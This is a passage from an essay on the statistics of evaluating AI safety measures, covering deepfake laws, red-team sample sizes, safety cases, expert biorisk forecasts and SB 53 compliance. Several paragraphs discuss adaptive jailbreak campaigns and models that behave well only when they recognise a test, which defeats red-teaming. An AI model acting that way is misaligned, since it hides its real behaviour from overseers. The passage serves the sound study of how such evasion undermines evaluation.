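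Later studies of the same ban disagree. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate 8.7 per cent fall in productivity, while *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) finds no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but a rise in productivity among less experienced programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks, which complicates all these estimates. As *Beyond Code* explains, such evasion dilutes the measured effect. If a quarter of Italian users kept their access, a 12 per cent fall among the rest would look like a 9 per cent fall overall. All three studies concern the ban's possible harm to programmers' output. They don't show whether the ban protected anyone's privacy, which was the authority's reason for imposing it.

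### Building a comparison

Sometimes no single comparison group is close enough. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several untreated groups:

synthetic outcome = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The researcher chooses them so that the weighted average of the untreated groups closely tracks the treated group before the measure, and treats any later gap between the two as the measure's effect. This assumes that the measure does not affect the untreated groups and that the close match would have continued without it.

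*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used the method to study the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down, and the researchers treated the two events as a single event. On each of three other websites, they compared sections devoted to fake or AI-generated images with a weighted average of other pornographic sections. One site's deepfake section gained 737 posts a week relative to its synthetic control. A second site's AI-generated section gained 103, and a request board on the forum 4chan gained 3,294.

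To judge whether chance could produce such gaps, the researchers repeated the calculation for each untreated section as if it had been the treated one. On the first site, the treated section diverged more than any of the other 26, which gives a P value of 1/27, or 0.037. On 4chan, the treated section also diverged the most, but the P value was 0.1, the lowest possible with ten sections.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity elsewhere instead of suppressing it. Activity on these sites kept growing, but the events' contribution is less clear. The comparison sections held mostly ordinary pornography, so a better image generator released that spring would have increased activity only in the deepfake sections. The first site's deepfake section began to grow faster than the comparison sections in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Migration can't easily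 explain the whole increase either, because MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years. The data end in September 2025, months before platforms had to comply with the law's removal rules, so the study tests the effect of the law's announcement more than that of its enforcement.

Displacement can also make a measure look more effective than it was. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models of real people in May 2025. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). A study of Civitai alone would have shown a success, and a study using Hugging Face as the comparison group would have exaggerated that success, because the ban increased the number of such models there.

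### Using a cut-off

Regression discontinuity takes advantage of a rule with a threshold. In late 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to AI personas, barred people under 18 from open-ended chats, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Users just short of their eighteenth birthday should closely resemble users just past it, so a researcher could calculate:

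effect at the cut-off = average outcome just below 18 − average outcome just above 18

The design assumes that people cannot choose their side of the cut-off and that nothing else relevant changes there. Both assumptions are doubtful here. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how easily people can sign up to Character.AI with a false age, although the company announced new age checks along with the ban. Many people also leave school at about 18. Even a sound result would apply to 17-year-olds and might not hold for 13-year-olds. No published study appears to have used this cut-off.

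### Incidents before and after

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to assess many measures at once by treating AI incidents as epidemiologists treat cases of a disease. Their main source was the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news reports. They converted monthly figures into standardised risk, which expresses each month's distance from the average in standard deviations:

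z = (value for the month − average) / standard deviation

Researchers compared average standardised risk in the six months before and after 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. Some differences looked large, such as a fall of 1.17 standard deviations after the first US federal policy on automated vehicles in 2016 and a rise of 1.97 after the second in 2017. But 17 independent tests would have a 58 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck alone, so the researchers adjusted the P values to limit the share of false alarms among their findings. None of the 17 events remained significant, and those listed individually all had an adjusted P value of 0.705.

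The main reason is probably a shortage of data. The database held 75 self-driving incidents over 128 months, and most months had none. The monthly average was 0.62 and the variance 0.75. If six typical months were followed by a perfect safety measure and then six months without incidents, the difference divided by its standard error would be 0.62 / √(0.75 / 6), or about 1.75. That gives a P value of about 0.11 even before any correction, so the test would usually miss a measure that ended all incidents.

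Abraham and colleagues offer another explanation, that companies respond too quickly for the method to separate a shock from the reaction to it. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in March 2018. The crash and the suspension therefore share two windows, and the method assigns each a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. This is a flaw in the design, but the data are too sparse to show that it explains the lack of significant results.

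For deepfakes, the team examined the three months on either side of 22 events, and adjusted the incident counts for publicity and the availability of software. Few events were followed by a significant change in risk. Risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, and rose by 1.77 after Facebook launched a contest to build deepfake detectors in December 2019. It did not change significantly after the EU AI Act entered into force in 2024. When the team grouped events into four waves and used six-month windows, risk rose significantly after the first two waves and did not change significantly after the other two.

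The researchers infer that platforms' own rules can reduce deepfake harm where international frameworks cannot. The TikTok result is weak support for such a broad claim. In 2020 the database was gaining about one deepfake incident every three to five months, so each three-month window would typically have held one or none. The same method gives about equally strong evidence that a detection contest caused a surge in deepfakes, which hardly anyone would believe.

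As at North Bank, a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes at about the same time, and the researchers themselves think a rising trend explains the increases after the first two waves. It also cannot rule out regression to the mean. Governments and companies tend to act after an unusually bad run of incidents, and a more ordinary run tends to follow even if nobody acts.

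### When the count changes and the harm does not

Incident counts have a further weakness, because they depend on more than the danger of the technology:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harm recorded

If use doubles, harm per use halves and the share of harm recorded rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the recorded count triples while the total harm stays the same.

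The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. In the news-based database, standardised risk was 0.37 higher over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in coverage. But California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, and in those reports Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Across all companies, the correlation between the two sources was only 0.12.

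New laws can create the same illusion. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state of California, so the official count started at zero when the law took effect and could only rise. A researcher who used that count to measure harm would conclude that the law had made AI more dangerous.

### Do staggered laws offer a natural experiment?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the European Union gained power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. These staggered dates might let researchers compare places that have such a law with places still waiting for one, as Corpus and colleagues compared countries with and without the writing tool.

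However, these laws act on developers, and the same few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, fall under all three. A company that tests a model more thoroughly because of SB 53 releases the same model in Texas and Japan. Suppose the law therefore reduces harmful incidents per million users from 100 to 60 in both California and Texas. Difference-in-differences then gives (60 − 100) − (60 − 100) = 0, so the study finds no effect even though the law prevented 40 per cent of incidents. Such spillover has happened before, when an order from Italy alone changed the Replika app worldwide.

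The dates are also less distinct as cutoffs because companies had time to adapt early. California's governor signed SB 53 three months before it took effect, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied for a year before regulators could enforce them. The laws' thresholds don't help much either. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A regression discontinuity would need many companies close to those thresholds, and a company can stay below the computing threshold by training a slightly smaller model.

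Comparing places remains useful for measures that operate where people use a product. Google varied its warnings by country, and a chatbot company could do the same with age checks or filters. Such comparisons are of little use for rules about how developers train and test a model before release. Researchers can more easily study how companies carried out those rules than what difference the rules made.

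Evaluators could study more if they had better records. Abraham and colleagues recommend compulsory incident reports in a standard format, due within 24 hours for the most severe incidents and 15 days for the mildest, with details such as whether anyone had audited the system before its release. Evaluators would also need monthly usage figures by country, and a log of when each safeguard went live, on which model and where. Reporting should begin well before the rule it is meant to test and keep the same definitions afterwards, or there will be no usable baseline. Regulators could also create the missing comparison group by letting companies phase in a safeguard country by country, and if they chose the order at random, the roll-out would be a randomised trial.

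## What evidence can there be about a disaster that has not happened?

Nobody knows of an epidemic that began with help from AI, so a study of such epidemics would have no cases. Waiting would add little evidence. Suppose the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3 per cent and a safeguard halves it. The chance of ten years with no epidemic is then 97.0 per cent without the safeguard and 98.5 per cent with it. Because a decade without an epidemic is almost equally likely in both cases, it multiplies the odds that the safeguard works by only 1.015.

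Comparing places also fails. Quasi-experiments need a place without the measure, but a contagious disease that began in an unprotected country would soon reach the protected ones. A global disaster would leave no unaffected place for comparison. Instead of measuring outcomes, evaluators therefore test systems before release, set out structured arguments that a system is safe, and ask people to estimate the risk.

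### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the model fails each request with probability p, and the requests are independent, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

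(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the resulting bound, 3/n for n clean tests, the rule of three. For 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. A model that failed at that rate would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and would fail 3,000 times a day if it received a million dangerous requests a day.

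Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses similar arithmetic to work out which claims adversarial testing can support. In this kind of testing, also called red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a model produces harmful answers at some worrying rate p and that it does so at half that rate. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by

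[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

The table applies this to several rates. Its middle column concerns AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts.

| Worrying rate of harm | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 prompts | Prompts needed for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

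Kaur's main result is that we can calculate how rare a harm must be before a test set can no longer provide useful evidence about it. If nobody can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts, even a perfect score will not double the odds that the model is the safer kind when the harm is rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Benchmarks provide better evidence about common harms than their critics suggest. At a worrying rate of 1 in 100, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing none is strong evidence that the model is safer, and seeing only one is still some evidence that it is.

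Using half the worrying rate as the comparison makes little difference. Comparing with zero would halve the number of prompts needed, but a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would still require about 230,000. A bigger uncertainty is which row of the table applies to catastrophic misuse, because nobody has good measurements of how often models give that sort of help. Kaur's conclusion about catastrophic harms therefore depends on those harms being very rare.

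Outsiders often can't do these calculations. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests.

### Attackers who adapt and models that notice

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. Neither is usually true. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. If m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ the correlation between results within a family, then roughly

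effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 1,000 prompts provide as much information as about 526 independent ones, and the upper bound nearly doubles, to 0.57 per cent. Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users. No large public collection of real attacks exists, so nobody can check how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

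An attacker can also keep trying. Even 1,000 tests without a failure could not rule out that 0.3 per cent of attacks succeed. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers should do better, because they can learn from each refusal what to try next.

Testers can imitate them by running a campaign in which each prompt builds on the last answer. But the prompts are then not independent, and Kaur argues that a campaign of a hundred such prompts counts as one test. After a single test without a failure, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the failure rate, which is almost no information.

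A campaign that fails to break a model can still be good evidence of safety if the testers break unsafe models much more often than acceptably safe ones. Suppose they would break 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety ninefold, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts would for a harm of 1 in 1,000. If the same testers would also break 85 per cent of the acceptable models, a failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and to find the real ones, a developer has to try its testers on a model it knows to be dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

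Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem for the method, because running more tests doesn't solve it. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass a million prompts as easily as a thousand, and the results will show only how it behaves under test. Checking the testers' skill on a model known to be dangerous doesn't solve this either, since that model may not hide anything, which would make the testers look more capable than they are.

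Adversarial testing for rare harms is much better at exposing a broken safeguard than at confirming that a safeguard works. Once testers have reproduced a harmful answer, they know the model can give it, but no number of refusals can show that the model is unable to.

### Arguing that a system is safe

No single test can show that an AI system is safe enough, so some developers and regulators want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a virus". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as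 a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Their taxonomy has seven types of evidence. The examples here are for a chatbot with a filter against questions about dangerous pathogens:

- empirical, such as red-team results for the filter
- mechanistic, such as findings about how the model represents virology internally
- comparative, such as a comparison with what people can already learn from the internet
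- expert-driven, such as virologists' opinions of the answers that got through
- formal methods, such as a mathematical proof that no answer can bypass the filter's code
- operational or field data, such as logs of blocked requests
- model-based, such as a simulation of how attackers would respond

The types can overlap, and the taxonomy does not rank them. It is useful for finding what a case is missing. For example, if all the evidence for the chatbot is empirical, a model that recognises tests could undermine the whole case.

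Writing out the argument also shows assumptions that a list of test results would not. Suppose the developer argues that a novice attacker faces two barriers, the filter and a lack of laboratory skill, and that each fails to stop the attacker one time in ten. If the barriers are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. But a determined attacker with some training is more likely than others to get past both, so the true figure could be closer to one in ten. A reviewer who sees the multiplication written down knows to ask for evidence that the barriers are independent.

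Safety cases suit AI systems less well than aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. When a company builds a product on another company's model, that model may change without notice, leaving the product's safety case out of date. There is also often no agreed standard of correct behaviour, so many safety cases argue instead that the system is no worse than what it replaces. This does little to establish safety if nobody has shown that the old system was safe.

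The most serious objection to safety cases is that they invite one-sided argument. The developer usually writes the case, wants to release the product, and chooses which tests to run and report, so it starts from the conclusion and looks for support. For example, in the report on its Beam model, Reflection treated an inconclusive trial as a sign that the model gives novices no material help.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that every argument for release has this bias, and that a safety case at least states each step openly enough for critics to challenge it. Lee and colleagues also propose giving critics a formal role. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would use a "Validator" to check whether a case is complete and consistent and whether its evidence is authentic, and oversight bodies could compare cases in a registry.

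The reply is only partly convincing. An outside reviewer can find a gap in the reasoning, but can't easily find an unfavourable test that the developer left out or chose not to run. Reviewers would need access to the unreported results and the power to run their own tests. A regulator could go further and pay a second team to write the case against release.

### Asking people for a probability

Neither a test nor a safety case gives the probability of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tried to estimate it with a survey. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

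The median expert put this risk at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The experts then considered the second scenario with two measures added. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards, and the law would require DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. With both measures in place, the median fell to 0.4 per cent, reversing about nine-tenths of the increase.

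This is rare evidence about a remedy as well as a danger, but it shows only what experts believe, because nobody observed the measures working. The 0.4 per cent figure covers both measures together, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone. Experts asked to imagine compulsory screening may also have imagined a world that was more cautious in other ways, and if so, some of the fall is due to those other precautions.

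One of the imagined scenarios soon happened. The median respondent had not expected AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By their own earlier answers, the experts should then have raised their estimate to 1.5 per cent. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute later put a similar question to another group, whose median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. This was despite a wider definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were different people, so the results don't show that anyone was inconsistent. Still, they are a reason to doubt that people can accurately predict how an event would change their estimates.

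The median also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at or below 0.005 per cent and a quarter put it at or above 1 per cent, which is 200 times higher. A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent one such outbreak every 40,000 years on the lower figure and one every 200 years on the higher. Any estimate of the safeguard's benefit in money will vary by the same factor.

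Some of the disagreement is easier to understand when forecasters split the question into parts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals and groups of up to five. It multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the shares who could make a virus, would avoid being stopped and would try in a given year, and by the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. Righetti estimates the annual risk at 0.15 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the estimate would rise to 1.0 per cent, with a range of 0.15 to 13. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1 per cent for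 the first estimate and 0.6 per cent for the second.

The advantage of such a model is that evidence can improve the estimate of one factor at a time. An uplift trial gives direct evidence about the share of people who could make a virus, but none about the share who would try. Righetti had to estimate that second share from a small number of past cases and from comparisons with other crimes and attacks.

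The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10 per cent or more if developers and governments carried on as they were. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Another panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

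Much of that gap comes from differing definitions. Saeri and colleagues counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would qualify. The institute's panel considered events that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Even so, the higher figures are hard to accept as probabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent. The risks overlap, which lowers the total, but the experts rated them one by one without having to check that their answers were consistent. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The numbers are more useful for ranking the risks than for estimating how likely each one is.

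### How the forecasts of the Active Site trial turned out

People who forecast catastrophes can seldom check their predictions against a result. The Active Site trial, which tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work, allowed such a check on a related question. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

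| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest on both figures, and the biosecurity experts fell between them and the virologists. The virologists expected about 31 of the 77 people with AI to finish, but four did. Virologists know the techniques best, but perhaps they have forgotten how hard a beginner finds them. The differences between the groups of forecasters could also be due to chance, because none of the comparisons Parry and colleagues report is statistically significant (the smallest P value is 0.065).

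The ranking also depends on which prediction is scored. The trial was meant to measure how much AI helps. Going by the medians, the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, and the virologists expected it to raise the rate by a third. The trial's ratio of success with AI to success without it was 0.79, so the virologists were closer on this measure, though the confidence interval (0.24 to 2.62) includes both predictions. The superforecasters did better at predicting how rarely novices would finish, with or without AI.

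Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and gave new estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

A small revision was reasonable, because the trial's result was imprecise and laboratory skill is only one thing an attacker needs. The estimates also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues describe as greater consensus. But respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, and people may move towards a group's opinion whether or not it is right.

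### Does accuracy in the short run carry over?

If people who forecast well over a year or two also agreed about catastrophe, we could give their opinion more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea with a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By the time of the institute's paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, so the best forecasters were about as worried as the worst.

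The tournament gives little reason to prefer one kind of forecaster either. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. Superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores by more than experts did, but in the Active Site survey they overestimated the success rate of novices with AI by less. A forecaster who generally expects low success rates, from machines and novices alike, would show both patterns without special insight into either question.

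Given the lack of correlation, a good record does not help us choose between someone who says 0.005 per cent and someone who says 1 per cent, though forecasts of catastrophe may still be useful. Part of the difficulty is that both people look right when a rare event does not happen. By the rule of three, rejecting the 1 per cent forecast would take about 300 independent questions of this kind without a single event. Rejecting a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent would take 1,000 years without one.

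AI forecasters have the same problem. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, and the institute now publishes the median forecast of four leading models. In September the models' forecast was a 6 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, compared with the expert panel's 2 per cent. The benchmark can't show which forecast is more accurate, because it can only score questions that already have answers.

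Long-range forecasts may also have biases that short-range ones lack. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) argues that forecasters who want to be proved right soon will tend to overestimate risks, because a failure can settle a question at any time, while continued safety settles it only at the deadline. The effect should grow with the length of the forecast, although the data come mostly from short forecasts. For the worst disasters, forecasters also have an incentive to underestimate the risk, because nobody would be left to reward a correct prediction.

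*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, to find out which forecasters and which early signs deserve attention. It acknowledges that using a record on such questions to judge forecasts of distant events is an unsolved problem. The milestones would be most useful if they were steps on the way to the disaster. Parry and colleagues' respondents have already predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would finish if the Active Site trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. They also said how they would revise their estimates of the yearly outbreak risk if 25 per cent finished with AI and 5 per cent without it, and their median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A repeat of the trial could test the predictions about novices, and a new survey afterwards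 could show whether people revise their risk estimates as they said they would.

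## What do studies of implementation add?

When the Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated how much two safeguards would lower the risk of an epidemic, they assumed that AI companies and DNA suppliers would carry them out. A process evaluation checks whether safeguards are carried out as assumed and, if not, why.

The UK Medical Research Council published guidance on such studies in 2015. The council had health programmes in mind, but its categories fit AI safety measures well. Suppose a software company requires a person to approve any action by an AI agent that deletes data. An evaluator would look at:

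- fidelity, or whether people carry out the measure as its designers intended (do reviewers read each request, or click "approve" without looking?)
- dose, or how much of it they deliver (how long does a reviewer spend on each request?)
- reach, or how much of the intended target it covers (do all the company's agents need approval, or only those in one department?)
- adaptation, or how people change it (has a team exempted small files to save time?)
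- mechanism, or how it produces its result (do reviewers catch mistakes, or do engineers give agents safer instructions because they know somebody will check?)
- context, or the circumstances that help or hinder it (do approvals lapse in the week before a product launch?)

A team that adapts a safety measure may improve it or weaken it. Exempting small files from review may give reviewers more time for large ones, but it may also leave an important file unreviewed. An evaluator can see from logs that the team made the change, but will usually have to interview people to learn why, and compare results to learn whether it did any damage.

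### Reading a null result

Suppose the company requires human approval for the actions of a random half of its agents, and both halves destroy about the same amount of data. If the logs show that reviewers approved 99 per cent of requests within two seconds, the trial hardly tested human approval, so it provides little evidence that approval doesn't work. Evaluators call this implementation failure, when people never properly carry out an idea, and distinguish it from theory failure, when they carry it out properly and it doesn't work.

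| | Harm fell | Harm did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| People carried out the measure | The measure may have worked | The idea may be wrong, or the study too small |
| People did not carry it out | Something else probably caused the fall | The idea remains untested |

Without process data, a company whose losses fell might credit reviewers who never read anything.

Partial delivery is more common than no delivery, and it can easily produce a null result. Suppose a filter halves the share of people who get a dangerous answer from a chatbot, from 10 to 5 per cent. A trial needs about 430 people per group to detect this with 80 per cent power, by the formula given earlier. If a software fault makes the filter run for only 30 per cent of the people assigned to it, the share falls only to 8.5 per cent. A trial of the same size would then miss the effect nearly nine times in ten, and detecting it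 with 80 per cent power would require about 5,850 people per group.

Analysing only the cases where people carried out the measure can mislead, as can counting only the regular attenders in the Active Site trial. If reviewers read carefully only when a request looks dangerous, the requests they read carefully may well turn out worse than the rest.

Implementation failure can also become an excuse, because a measure's supporters can nearly always find some lapse to blame after a disappointing trial. The Medical Research Council therefore asks researchers to state whether they analysed their process data before or after they knew the outcome. A measure is also of limited use if it works only when people behave better than they usually do. If staff at several companies switch off the same filter because it blocks too much ordinary work, for example, the filter is partly at fault.

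### Scoring companies against their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how AI companies have carried out their safety commitments. It covers eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect their model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model. The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

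Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people who each gave a point about half the time would agree on about half the combinations by chance, so 76 per cent is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The team blames much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments, such as promises to work on "protecting children" that didn't specify what that would involve.

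OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Some of the companies also barely develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

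Points can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got its point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The rubric records that a company took some relevant step, but gives little idea of dose or reach, such as how many hours outsiders spent testing a model or how many of the company's models they tested.

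The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would probably have done so anyway, since it helps sell the models. The researchers recommend that, six months after making such commitments, companies publish what they did about each one and what they would not otherwise have done.

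### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 has required some practices of this kind since January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its abilities, limitations and safety assessment results. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

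*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines how California is putting the law into practice. Because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify what they say. The verification is much less developed. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and which incident reports need attention first.

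Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized it more bluntly in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group objected that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check that they keep them, so enforcement would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 left the audits out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

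A law that binds companies to their own promises may also encourage them to promise less. A developer that keeps sixteen of its twenty promises has a compliance rate of 80 per cent, while a rival that makes four easy promises and keeps them all has a rate of 100 per cent, though it may have done much less. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has accused Anthropic of something similar. In criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin calls the company's "frontier compliance framework" a weaker alternative to its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. This is a critic's description, but evaluators should check whether the document that the law enforces is the one that staff work from.

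California has since begun to fill the gap. In September 2026 it passed two laws that set standards for AI auditors and create a register of them. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. In November a state report recommended baseline state standards, compulsory independent testing from training to deployment, and wider reporting of incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced these proposals, which are not yet law. They suggest that the state does not think published frameworks are enough.

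### An outside review of a company's own case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and another is that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. The claim about safeguards is largely about implementation, because a monitor can't limit damage unless it covers the places where the models work and somebody responds to its alarms.

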